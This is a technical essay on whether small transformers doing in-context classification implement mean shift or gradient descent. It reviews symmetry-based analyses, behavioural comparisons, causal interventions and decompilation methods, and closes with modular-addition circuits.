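After the first step, kernel gradient descent has a classifier $f_1$ that assigns probabilities $p_i$ to each context example. The second step is

$$f_2(x) = f_1(x) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,k(x_i,x).$$

The features and kernel are the same as before. Only the residuals $y_i - p_i$ have changed. They are smaller for examples the classifier already gets right, so each step gives more weight to the remaining errors.

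The recursion with positive scalars behaves differently:

| | Kernel gradient descent | Recursion with positive scalars |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Stay fixed | Move in every layer |
| Similarity between two examples | Stays fixed | Changes with their features and labels |
| Label signal from an example that fits its surroundings | Shrinks | Grows |

In the example with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), each context point starts with a centered label entry of 0.5 for its own class. The recursion with scalars (1, 5, 0.08, 0.1) raises that entry to 0.55. A gradient step of comparable size, with $\alpha = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, gives each point's correct class a probability of 51.2%, so the residual falls to 0.488.

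This looks like a clean separation, but it depends on the scalars being positive. The same family of weights also contains a version of two-step gradient descent. To see this, keep the features fixed ($\alpha' = 0$), take labels out of the attention scores ($\gamma = 0$) and use the same $\alpha$ in both layers. Let $Y$ hold the centered labels of the context examples, $A$ their attention weights on one another, and $a$ the query's attention weights on them. The recursion then gives the query

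$$\gamma'_1\,aY + \gamma'_2\,a\,(Y + \gamma'_1 AY) = (\gamma'_1+\gamma'_2)\,aY + \gamma'_1\gamma'_2\,aAY.$$

Now compare gradient descent on squared error, with the centered labels as targets and the attention weights as the normalized kernel. Two steps of size 1 give

$$aY + a\,(Y - AY) = 2\,aY - aAY.$$

The two expressions are equal if $\gamma'_1 + \gamma'_2 = 2$ and $\gamma'_1\gamma'_2 = -1$, so one scalar is about −0.414 and the other about 2.414. For the query (0.8, 0.6) and $\alpha = 1$, both calculations give class 1 a score of 0.0766.

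The block pattern in the weights therefore doesn't rule out gradient descent, even with two layers. The deciding factor is the sign of $aAY$, which carries evidence from one example to the query through another. If it is positive, examples reinforce each other's labels, and if it is negative, an example counts for less when others already account for its label.

This exact match is for squared error, but Lutz and colleagues train with cross-entropy. A second cross-entropy step requires the probabilities $p_i$, and an attention layer has no operation that applies a softmax to each example's class scores. The softmax is nearly linear when scores are small, so the match would still hold approximately for small steps. Also, with fixed features and a common $\alpha$, no real values of $\gamma'$ reproduce three or more equal steps exactly.

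*On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data* (Wang, Convertino and colleagues, 2025) gets around the first problem by changing the architecture. It studies functional gradient descent, which improves a function directly instead of adjusting a fixed list of weights; kernel gradient descent is one form of it. Each block has a self-attention layer followed by a cross-attention layer (where one set of tokens attends to another), and a stack of blocks can perform several steps of functional gradient descent exactly on categorical data. These blocks were built for the purpose, though, and the transformers of Lutz and colleagues have only self-attention.

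### Normalized gradient descent in deep softmax transformers

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) gives an exact multi-step construction with ordinary softmax attention. There are two classes, labeled $y_i = \pm 1$, and each context token stores the product $z_i = y_i x_i$. Another token holds the weight vector $\theta$ of a linear classifier. The task is to output a good $\theta$ rather than classify one query.

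An example is on the correct side of the border if $\langle\theta, z_i\rangle$ is positive. The exponential loss penalizes low values:

$$L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i e^{-\langle\theta, z_i\rangle}.$$

Dividing its negative gradient by the loss itself gives

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_i \frac{e^{-\langle\theta,z_i\rangle}}{\sum_m e^{-\langle\theta,z_m\rangle}}\,z_i.$$

The fractions are softmax weights with scores $-\langle\theta, z_i\rangle$. An attention layer can therefore compute this sum exactly and add a multiple of it to $\theta$, so $L$ layers perform $L$ steps. The method is called normalized gradient descent because it divides the gradient by the loss, which keeps the steps from becoming tiny as the loss falls.

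In the opening example, with A as 1 and B as −1, the stored products for the three labeled points are (2, 1), (−1, −3) and (3, −1). Starting from $\theta = (0, 0)$, each gets a weight of 1/3, so a step of size 1 gives $\theta = (1.33, -1)$. The values of $\langle\theta, z_i\rangle$ are then 1.67, 1.67 and 5. In the next layer, the first two examples each get 49% of the attention, and the third, which is already far from the border, gets less than 2%. The query (1, 2) is classified as B after each step.

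This construction and the extracted recursion both use softmax attention and repeat a simple operation in each layer, but their attention patterns would look quite different. The construction attends to the examples that the current classifier handles worst, while the recursion, when its scalars are positive, attends to examples with similar features and labels.

The result about expressive power holds for any set of context examples. Since the examples in this task are always linearly separable, known theory implies that the direction of $\theta$ approaches the classifier with the largest margin. For a fixed step size, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to $\log n / L$. By itself, the result shows only that suitable weights exist.

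Zhang and Cao also prove a result about training, but only for a single layer. They start all weights at zero and train the layer to reproduce one step of plain gradient descent, with step size $\rho$, on Gaussian data whose features each have variance $s^2$. During training, only two numbers in the weights become nonzero: $C_1$, which scales the update, and $C_2$, which scales the scores. When the number of examples is at least on the order of the squared dimension, these numbers converge to values close to $(\rho e^{s^2/2}, 1)$.

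They emphasize that the layer learns normalized gradient descent from a teacher that uses plain gradient descent, and suggest that transformers may discover algorithms different from the ones they learn from. This is weaker evidence for discovery than it sounds, because a layer with weights of this form cannot implement plain gradient descent. The softmax always divides by a sum, so any positive $C_1$ and $C_2$ implement normalized gradient descent on rescaled data. With many examples and dimensions, the loss at the random starting vector is nearly the same for every prompt, about $e^{s^2/2}$. Multiplying the teacher's step size by this value cancels the division almost exactly, so the layer matches its teacher as closely as its form allows.

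The two methods give different results when the layer runs repeatedly. Zhang and Cao ran their trained layer repeatedly with the same weights at every depth and tested it on prompts with 500 examples from other distributions. Its intermediate results stayed close to those of normalized gradient descent and were consistently more accurate than those of plain gradient descent.

They also trained looped models with 5, 10 and 20 layers from scratch, with the true classifier's direction as the target and no gradient descent teacher. The weights of the 20-layer model developed the same structure as the construction. This is the best evidence that deep softmax transformers can learn a form of gradient descent for classification without being shown it. But they have no theory for this end-to-end training, and the setup favors the result because the input reserves a place for a classifier, the loss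 is lower when the model writes a good one there, and every layer shares the same weights.

Lutz and colleagues' models have none of these features. Their tokens also hold $x_i$ and $y_i$ side by side. Zhang and Cao show that a small additional network can turn these tokens into the products $y_i x_i$, but Lutz and colleagues leave such networks out. The construction therefore doesn't transfer directly to their architecture.

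### Is gradient descent a misleading abstraction?

Lutz and colleagues call the common hypothesis that transformers simulate an optimizer "a misleading abstraction" for in-context classification. They argue that gradient descent updates a classifier on fixed features, while in their recursion the features and labels change together.

The claim is wrong for one layer, because the recursion is then exactly a step of kernel gradient descent, with a step size that depends on the query. For deeper models, it would be right if the features move enough to affect the predictions and if the labels reinforce one another. But Lutz and colleagues don't report the learned scalars, and the pattern of weights alone is also consistent with fixed features and error-correcting updates. They compare the unconstrained model's outputs with those of the symmetrized model, the extracted recursion and other unconstrained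 models, but not with those of multi-step gradient descent, so they don't show that gradient descent would match less well.

*In-Context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch et al., 2024) reexamined earlier claims that in-context learning matches gradient descent. According to Lutz and colleagues' summary, whether the two appear to match can depend on the evaluation criterion. At depth one, even a perfect match on every criterion would not settle whether to call the computation mean shift or gradient descent.

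Defenders of the gradient descent account could also point out that mean shift is a gradient method itself, since it moves points uphill on an estimate of the data's density. The recursion has a similar interpretation. For a query with features $x$ and label entries $y$, define

$$E(x,y) = \log\sum_j e^{\alpha\langle x,x_j\rangle + \gamma\langle y^c,y_j^c\rangle}.$$

The gradient of $E$ is $\alpha\sum_j a_j x_j$ for the features and $\gamma\sum_j a_j y_j^c$ for the labels. If the scalars are positive, each layer moves the query uphill on $E$, with step sizes $\alpha'/\alpha$ for the features and $\gamma'/\gamma$ for the labels.

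This reply refutes a general claim that no gradients are involved, but it also makes "gradient descent" a much weaker hypothesis. $E$ measures how well the query aligns with the examples, not a classifier's errors on them, so climbing $E$ is not the same as fitting a classifier. For deep models, the important disagreement is over whether later layers correct errors on the context examples or reinforce the labels already there.

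Lutz, Haris and colleagues named mean shift in the subtitle of an earlier conference listing, *Symmetry Reveals the In-Context Classifier*, but not in the title of a preprint version, *Layerwise Dynamics for In-Context Classification in Transformers*. The earlier abstract said that the dynamics implement "label-aware mean-shift" and provably amplify class separation. The final abstract calls them "a geometry-driven algorithmic motif" and says that they *can* provably amplify it. The main text still uses "coupled mean-shift". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the theorem covers only some of the possible scalars.

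### A measurement that would separate the accounts

One could test the accounts by changing the label of an example that affects the query mainly through another example. The query and two examples, $u$ and $v$, would be points of equal length in a plane, with $u$ at 60° from the query and $v$ at 120° in the same direction. With $u$ labeled as class A, one would change the label of $v$ from B to A and record how the query's score for A changes.

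An accurate model should lower the score when $u$ and $v$ are both in class A, because the hidden direction of A then probably lies between them, further from the query than if only $u$ were in A. A drop would therefore not favor either account, but its cause would help distinguish them. In gradient descent, $v$ partly explains the label of $u$, so $u$ has a smaller residual and contributes less. In the recursion with positive scalars, a drop has to come from the features, for instance because $u$ moves toward $v$ and away from the query.

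The experiment should therefore run twice, once normally and once with every token's features restored to their original values after each layer. If the drop still occurs with the features restored, the model is correcting errors on fixed features, as gradient descent does. If the drop disappears or becomes a rise, the movement of the features caused it.

A two-layer calculation shows the expected difference. Suppose the context contains only $u$ and $v$, $\alpha$ times each point's squared length is 4, and labels don't affect attention. With the features fixed, changing $v$'s label to A lowers the query's score for A by 0.10 under the gradient descent scalars (−0.414 and 2.414). With $\gamma' = 1$ in both layers, the same change raises the score by 0.17. The scalars add up to 2 in both cases, so each example's label has the same direct effect on the query's score, and the difference comes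 entirely from $v$'s influence through the context examples.

In a real prompt, the other 62 examples would add noise, so measuring the change would require averaging over many prompts. The symmetrized model is the better place to start because its feature and label columns have clear roles. An unconstrained model might also store other intermediate results in the feature columns, and restoring those columns could then remove the drop even if the model performed gradient descent.

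## Does the symmetrized model run the original's procedure?

The extracted recursion comes from the symmetrized model, which Lutz and colleagues trained separately from the unconstrained one. They compare how the two models behave and conclude that the symmetrized model is a "faithful proxy" that runs the same algorithm in a more readable form.

### How closely the two models agree

In their broadest comparison, Lutz and colleagues measure the accuracy of both models while varying the depth from 2 to 16 layers, the number of context examples from 8 to 40, the number of features from 6 to 18 and the margin from 0 to 1. The two accuracy curves are nearly identical throughout, so enforcing symmetry doesn't make the task harder to learn. But models with equal accuracy can make very different predictions. Two models that each classify 85% of queries correctly could disagree on up to 30% of them,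 if they never misclassified the same query.

They therefore also compare the models prompt by prompt, on 2,048 prompts from the original task, using three measures:

- *Correct-class probability.* This is one number per prompt.
- *Query gradient.* This is the change in each class score when each of the query's features shifts slightly. With three classes and seven features, it consists of 21 numbers, which describe the orientation of the class borders near the query.
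- *Context influence.* This is the strength of each class score's response to a small shift in each example's features. With 64 examples, it consists of 192 numbers.

The gradients here measure how the output changes with the input. They are different from the gradients used to update the weights during training.

For the last two measures, Lutz and colleagues report the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists of numbers have the same ranking and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The correlation between an unconstrained and a symmetrized model on the same prompt is above 0.95 for query gradients and about 0.8 for context influence. Two unconstrained models from different training runs agree about equally well. The correlation is close to 0 in a control that compares one model's results on two different prompts. All these scores are averages over ten training runs.

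Each measure rules out a different alternative. Matching probabilities for the correct class rule out the possibility that the models succeed on different prompts. This measure doesn't compare how the models divide the remaining probability, so (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) count as a perfect match if the first class is correct.

Matching query gradients make it unlikely that the models agree at the tested points but have decision boundaries that run in different directions. They don't show that the models are equally sensitive to the query, because doubling all of one model's gradients leaves the correlation between the two sets unchanged.

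Context influence tests whether the models rely on the same examples. A model that used only the five nearest examples would have a very different profile from one that used all 64. But the measure keeps only the size of each response, so if moving an example to the left raised a class score in one model and lowered it equally in the other, the measured influence would be the same. The measure also covers changes to the examples' features but not to their labels. This matters in deeper models, where the choice between mean shift and gradient descent depends largely on how one example's label affects another's contribution.

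### Two missing baselines

The different-prompt control is easy to beat. It shows that the correlations don't come from the architecture alone, but any two competent classifiers should agree better on the same prompt than on different ones, because both estimate the same hidden class directions. If two methods' query gradients each had an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.98 with the true directions, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.92, whatever their procedures.

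A better control would be a method that solves the task in a known, different way. Logistic regression is an obvious candidate, since Lutz and colleagues already use it as an accuracy baseline and its query gradient is its fitted weights. If logistic regression matched the unconstrained transformer almost as well as the symmetrized transformer does, the high correlation would mostly reflect the task rather than a shared procedure.

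The second missing baseline is the agreement between two symmetrized models. Suppose their context influence had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.8 for two unconstrained models. If both kinds of model ran the same procedure and differed only by random variation between runs, we would expect a correlation of roughly $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.87$ between a symmetrized model and an unconstrained one. The observed 0.8 would then be evidence of a systematic difference. If two symmetrized models also agreed at only 0.8, it would not be.

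The value of 0.8 for two unconstrained models may reflect small random differences in the weights. It may also mean that ordinary training leads to somewhat different procedures from run to run, in which case there would be no single original procedure for the symmetrized model to share.

### What averaging over runs hides

For the closest match in probabilities, Lutz and colleagues first average the predictions of five training runs of each model and then compare the averages. They use the same kind of comparison for the compressed rules and the other tasks:

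| Compared with the unconstrained model | $R^2$ of correct-class probabilities |
|---|---|
| Symmetrized model, original task | above 0.96 |
| Rule with three numbers per matrix, original task | about 0.96 |
| Rule with two numbers per matrix, original task | about 0.9 |
| Symmetrized model, nearest centroid | above 0.95 |
| Symmetrized model, partly labelled prompts | 0.92 |

Single runs of the two models may agree less well than their five-run averages do. Suppose each run's prediction is a part common to all runs of both models plus an independent deviation. Averaging five runs divides the variance of the deviations by five. An $R^2$ of 0.96 between the averages would then correspond to only about 0.82 between single runs.

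Averaging also removes some of the asymmetry that distinguishes the two models, so the averaged unconstrained model may resemble the symmetrized model more than any single run does. One unconstrained run may slightly favor the first feature and another the fourth, and these preferences tend to cancel. The earlier result on ensembles showed that an average of networks can be symmetric even when the individual networks aren't.

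Averaging could hide a mixture of procedures in the same way. Dragutinović and colleagues found that most of their one-layer models attended to similar examples, while a few subtracted the labels of dissimilar ones. Two ensembles with the same proportion of each type would make similar average predictions, although two randomly chosen networks might work differently. This problem affects the correlations for query gradients and context influence less, because they compare models on each prompt before averaging the scores.

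The compressed rules matter most for the argument because the recursion is one of them. When Lutz and colleagues fix the centering coefficient, $R^2$ drops from 0.96 to 0.9. They don't explain the drop, but it is fairly small in terms of probabilities. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the typical difference is 0.06 at an $R^2$ of 0.96 and about 0.095 at 0.9. This is still a close match for a rule with 20 numbers, but only in probabilities. Lutz and colleagues report the gradient comparisons for the symmetrized model, not for the compressed rules.

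The lower value for partly labelled prompts is hard to interpret without a run-to-run baseline for that task. The two kinds of model may differ more on this task, or all runs may vary more.

### From the same behavior to the same procedure

The inference from these results to a shared procedure has three premises:

1. On prompts from the task, the two models give almost the same outputs.
2. Their outputs respond in almost the same way to small changes in the prompt.
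3. Two transformers that agree in both respects go through the same steps, apart from their choice of internal coordinates.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, at least for averages over runs. The evidence for premise 2 is also good, apart from the missing directions and labels. Premise 3 is the weak point. Lutz and colleagues treat it as part of what the comparisons show and don't defend it separately.

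Premise 3 is reasonable for a single layer. As shown earlier, symmetric predictions then determine the pattern of every weight that matters, so few other procedures are possible. With two layers, premise 3 can fail even among models that have exactly the recursion's form.

In the two-layer version of gradient descent from the previous section, where the features stay fixed, the class scores depend on $\gamma'_1$ and $\gamma'_2$ only through their sum and product. Swapping the two scalars changes neither, so a model with −0.414 in the first layer and 2.414 in the second computes exactly the same function as one with these values in the opposite order.

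The table follows both models on the earlier example, with (1, 0) in class 1, (0, 1) in class 2, the query (0.8, 0.6) and $\alpha = 1$:

| Query's label entry for class 1 | −0.414, then 2.414 | 2.414, then −0.414 |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | −0.021 | 0.120 |
| After layer 2 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| After layer 2, if we reset the query's label entries to zero after layer 1 | 0.097 | −0.044 |

The first model begins with evidence for the wrong class and then outweighs it. The second overshoots and then removes some of the evidence. Their outputs are equal on every prompt, so their query gradients and context influence are equal too, and all three measures would give a perfect score. Both models also respect the symmetries exactly in each layer, so random permutations during training would not favor one over the other.

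A change of coordinates doesn't account for the whole difference. Multiplying the query's label entries by −5.8 after the first layer would turn the first model's values into the second's. For the context examples, the same map would have to leave the original labels unchanged and multiply what the first layer added to them by −5.8. The labels and the additions occupy the same entries, so no linear map can do both.

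Whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose of the comparison, as Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argued. The recursion is supposed to describe what happens in each layer, and for that purpose the two models differ, because they perform the two steps in a different order. Someone who cares only about the predictions can ignore the order and might call them a single algorithm.

There is no evidence that the trained models of Lutz and colleagues differ in this way. Their features probably move, and their scalars probably vary from layer to layer in other ways. The example shows only that a perfect match in behavior would not by itself establish the layerwise claim.

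### Do matching sensitivities settle the question?

Lutz and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but their choice of measures suggests a reply. They compare gradients because matching sensitivities constrains a model more than matching outputs does. They take the results to show that both models have the same local decision rule and use the examples in the same way.

The reply is correct about approximate matches. The functions $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, so their outputs would look nearly equal in a comparison. Comparing their gradients would clearly distinguish them, because the first has a slope of 1 everywhere while the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11.

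However, the gradients constrain only the function a model computes. If two smooth functions have equal outputs throughout a region, their gradients there must also be equal. Measuring gradients helps to establish that two models compute the same function when we can test only a limited number of prompts, but it can't distinguish between two procedures for computing that function, as the pair of two-layer models shows.

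A better defense is that the models have the same architecture and training setup, and five attention layers can carry out only a limited number of procedures. If the models also behave alike, a shared procedure is a sensible first guess. But this guess needs testing, because Dragutinović and colleagues obtained two different solutions from training setups that differed only in their random starting weights.

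Agreement on ordinary prompts is unsurprising, because training pushes both models toward the same ideal answers. A harder behavioral test is to triple every feature. This leaves the correct class unchanged, but in the recursion it has the same effect as multiplying every $\alpha$ by 9, so the recursion predicts a definite probability for each enlarged prompt. If the unconstrained model's attention also depended on products of features and labels, those products would initially grow only threefold, and its probabilities could differ from the recursion's. Agreement on the enlarged prompts would be stronger evidence of a shared procedure than another match on the training distribution, although it would still concern only outputs.

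### Intervening on hidden states

A causal intervention changes a model's internal state partway through the computation, then runs the remaining layers on the changed state. If a proposed procedure is right, the output should change as the procedure implies. The last row of the table above shows such an intervention, which resets the query's label entries to zero after the first layer. The first model still predicts class 1, but the second model's prediction moves to class 2, so the intervention distinguishes two models that no comparison of inputs and outputs could tell apart.

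Lutz and colleagues change the unconstrained model's prompts, for instance by replacing unlabeled points with noise, and simplify the symmetrized model's weights. They report no intervention on the unconstrained model's hidden states, and neither experiment shows whether those states have the roles that the recursion gives them.

The models are small, so this is easy to test. One could reset the query's label entries after each layer of the unconstrained model in turn and compare the resulting probabilities with those the recursion gives after the same change. One could also replace the context examples' features after layer 2 with those from another prompt and make the same comparison. The skip connection preserves some of the label columns' original meaning in every layer, so these experiments make sense even if the weights look irregular.

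Another test would run the first two layers of the unconstrained model, then the last three of the symmetrized one. If this hybrid classified well, the two models' intermediate states would have to be largely interchangeable. A failure would be ambiguous, because the models could still follow the same procedure in different coordinates. One could allow for this by fitting a linear map between the two halves on one set of prompts and testing it on another.

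A simpler experiment would take the weight blocks that link features with labels, which are zero in the recursion, and set them to zero in the unconstrained model. This would show whether the irregular entries in those blocks contribute to the model's predictions. If accuracy held up, the irregularity would appear not to matter, as Lutz and colleagues propose. If accuracy collapsed, the entries would be part of how the model works, though they might still encode the recursion in other coordinates.

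Interventions can put a network into states that it never reaches on any real prompt, and its response there may have little to do with its normal operation. Inserting states from other real prompts is less risky than setting values to zero, but the combined state may still be unusual.

### Simplifying the trained model itself

Another way to avoid relying on a second model is to start from the trained network and remove whatever it doesn't need. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does this for small transformers that process sequences of symbols. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" determines which positions each position attends to, "aggregate" collects information from those positions, and element-wise operations transform the result at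 each position.

The first of the method's two stages translates the transformer into a program that computes exactly the same function. This requires replacing each normalization step with a linear operation, which Huang and colleagues find changes little in many of the models that interest them. The program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the network's depth. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model becomes a program of 56 lines and a four-layer model becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

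The second stage shortens the program by causal pruning. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original model's. To scale this, they unfold and prune the program in stages instead of writing it out in full. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "attend to the previous position". They count the result as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the original model at every position that training covered.

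For finding the most frequent character, both programs reduce to three lines, which count the characters and favor the one with the highest count. For copying a string in which no symbol repeats, the extracted program records which symbol precedes each position, then finds the position whose preceding symbol matches the current one. For example, when it is copying D A C B and has just written A, it finds the C that follows A and writes it next.

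Huang and colleagues trained their models on sequences shorter than about 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, some models generalized to the longer sequences. Decompilation succeeded for these models and failed for those that did not generalize. In a second set of tasks, based on formal languages, models for 14 languages generalized, and decompilation succeeded for nine of these languages. It failed for all three languages whose models did not generalize.

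This is more direct evidence about a trained network than a comparison with a separately trained one, because it requires no assumption about a proxy. The first stage preserves the network's internal states, because one can recover them from the program's variables. Each pruning step then tests whether a connection matters to that network.

The later steps bring back some of the same uncertainty, though, because Huang and colleagues refit some functions, optimize some matrices to contain only a few whole numbers, and judge the result by its outputs. A program can count as faithful even if it differs from the model on up to a tenth of the inputs. Failing to find a short program also doesn't show that none exists. The method failed on one of the formal languages, balanced brackets nested at most three deep, because the normalization could not be made linear.

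Different training runs and different penalties on length can produce different programs, although Huang and colleagues say the programs are often similar in practice. They found two programs for copying strings in which each pair of neighboring symbols occurs only once. One computes statistics about groups of three symbols with an element-wise operation, while the other uses only attention. Programs that succeed at the same task can therefore use different procedures, even when both are short and readable.

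The method assumes a finite set of symbols, so it does not apply directly to the classifiers of Lutz and colleagues, whose tokens are points with continuous coordinates. But the idea would carry over easily. Their models have no normalization or multilayer perceptrons and only one attention head per layer, so they can be expanded exactly. The expansion starts with two variables, features and labels, and the number doubles in each layer, reaching 64 after five. Pruning the unconstrained model in this form would show which interactions between features and labels it uses. If only those in the recursion survived, the symmetrized model would no longer be needed as evidence about the unconstrained one.

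### When several explanations fit

Even causal tests may not narrow the possible explanations to one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) on two common approaches: proposing an algorithm and looking for it in the network, and isolating the relevant part of the network (its circuit) before interpreting it. Neither approach singles out one explanation, since a circuit can fit several algorithms and vice versa. Researchers have had a dispute of this kind over networks trained on group multiplication, the operation that combines two members of a group.

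Passing an intervention test would therefore not prove that the model runs the recursion, since a different procedure might predict the same results. Tests are most useful when specific rival procedures predict different results, as when we reset the query's label entries to distinguish between the two orders of $\gamma'$.

The second difficulty is deciding which internal states correspond to which steps. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map from the network's hidden states to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal matching becomes too easy if this map can be any function.

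The pair of two-layer models shows how this can happen. No linear map turns the first model's context states into the second's, but a nonlinear one does. After the first layer, the first model's centered entry for class 1 is between 0.29 and 0.71 for every example in class 1 and between −0.71 and −0.29 for every example in class 2, so its sign gives the original label. The map can subtract that label, multiply the rest by −5.8 and add the label back. For the example (1, 0), this turns 0.404 into 1.058, the second model's value. With such a map, the two procedures look the same at every step.

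If the map were flexible enough, it could run the whole recursion itself and output any intermediate value, because the hidden state before the first layer is just the prompt. Even an untrained network would then appear to contain the recursion.

If we allow only permutations of the coordinates, however, we may miss a procedure that a network carries out in rotated coordinates. Lutz and colleagues worry about this kind of hidden regularity. Linear maps are a common compromise, since they can undo a rotation but can't compute a classifier's intermediate results from raw examples. The choice of maps still affects the conclusion, so anyone claiming that two models share a procedure should state which maps they allow.

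### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva compare models more directly, by asking whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They tie each interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction because they find that defining "algorithm" independently of any level of detail leads to pathological results.

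They turn this into a test called congruity. It works as follows:

1. Create variants of each model by changing parts that have no causal effect on its behavior. These variants should have the same interpretation as the model.
2. Measure how well a linear map can translate the hidden states of one model into those of another, and the reverse.
3. Check whether each model is closer to its own variants than to the other model.

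The score is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variants, and 1 if it is closer to them only half the time, which means hidden states don't help tell the two models apart.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on models whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and used RASP to turn them into transformers. They then generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs were nearly the same.

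Congruity was high between models that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The hidden states therefore contained information about the procedure that accuracy did not reveal. The intermediate value of 0.43 also suggests that equivalence can come in degrees, as in Blass's example of a gradual transition from insertion sort to mergesort.

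Sun and Toneva also applied the test to language models on the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with the earlier findings. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they can only suggest possible reasons.

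A comparison of this kind would fill the largest gap in the case for the recursion. One could compare hidden states layer by layer between two unconstrained models, between two symmetrized models, and between one of each. Using linear maps would allow for rotated coordinates but could still distinguish some procedures from others. If the mixed pairs were as similar as the others, premise 3 would have its first direct support.

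The method would need some adaptation because it relies on parts of a network that can change without affecting its behavior, and the transformers of Lutz and colleagues have few obvious ones. The unread entries in the last layer qualify, but changing them affects only features that no later layer uses. Other training runs would provide more variation, but they can't serve as variants because the test is partly meant to find out whether they follow the same procedure.

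## Group multiplication: successive explanations from the same symmetry

Group multiplication is a simpler task than in-context classification. A network receives two members of a finite group, $x$ and $y$, and must output their product $xy$, so every member of the group is a class. The correct answers form one fixed table, and mathematicians know its symmetry completely. Multiplying $x$ on the left by any member $g$ turns the answer $xy$ into $gxy$, and multiplying $y$ on the right by any member $h$ turns it into $xyh$. The table is small enough to test a trained network on every possible input.

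The input contains none of this structure, because each member of the group has an arbitrary name. The network learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each name. Researchers train the network on part of the table and test it on the rest. Even under these favorable conditions, they have explained the trained networks in several different ways.

### Adding on a clock

Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Addition modulo $n$ works the same way, with $n$ in place of 12. The integers from 0 to $n-1$ form a group under this operation, where multiplying two elements means adding them modulo $n$.

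In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Unlike the transformers of Lutz and colleagues, it has four attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, with 512 neurons that each apply ReLU to a weighted sum. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It first memorized these pairs and only much later learned to answer the others, a delay that researchers call grokking.

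The trained network's embeddings arrange the numbers in circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/n$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle. Attention and the neurons then combine the two inputs according to the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

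Finally, each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

For 2 + 5 modulo 6 with $k = 1$, neighboring numbers are 60° apart. The number 2 is at 120°, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.87, and 5 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The identities give a cosine of −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 and a sine of 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 1, which is 2 + 5 modulo 6. The answers 0 to 5 get the scores 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −0.5.

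Modulo 113, a single circle scores the correct answer only slightly higher than its neighbors on the circle, 1 versus 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles with different frequencies. These scores all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues show that five cosine terms, one for each frequency, explain 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores. They also tested whether the network relies on these terms. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Only ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, seem to matter. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

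### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure the Clock and shows that a small change to the architecture can produce a different one. The paper compares two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. The Clock has to multiply information about one number by information about the other, and ordinary attention can help with this because its weights depend on the input. With constant attention, the transformer is essentially a multilayer perceptron.

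Both networks arrange the numbers in circles, but the one with constant attention averages the two points instead of adding their angles. Three pairs have the sum 1 modulo 6:

| Pair | Average of the two points |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (0.75, 0.43) |
| 3 and 4 | (−0.75, −0.43) |
| 2 and 5 | (0, 0) |

All three averages lie on one line through the center of the circle, at an angle of 30°. Each of the other sums has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by finding the line closest to the average. This amounts to choosing a pair of opposite slices in a pizza, and Zhong and colleagues call the procedure the Pizza.

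Absolute values are enough to do this, and ReLU neurons can compute them easily. The method uses the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, which is never off by more than 0.17. In a simple version, the network turns the average $(u, v)$ into

$$\left(|u|-|v|,\; \frac{|u+v|-|u-v|}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

For 0 and 1, this gives (0.32, 0.61), which points at 63°, close to 60°, the position of the number 1. The pair 3 and 4 gives the same result, because taking absolute values removes the change of sign. The pair 2 and 5 gives (0, 0), which provides no information about their sum. Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated combinations in trained networks.

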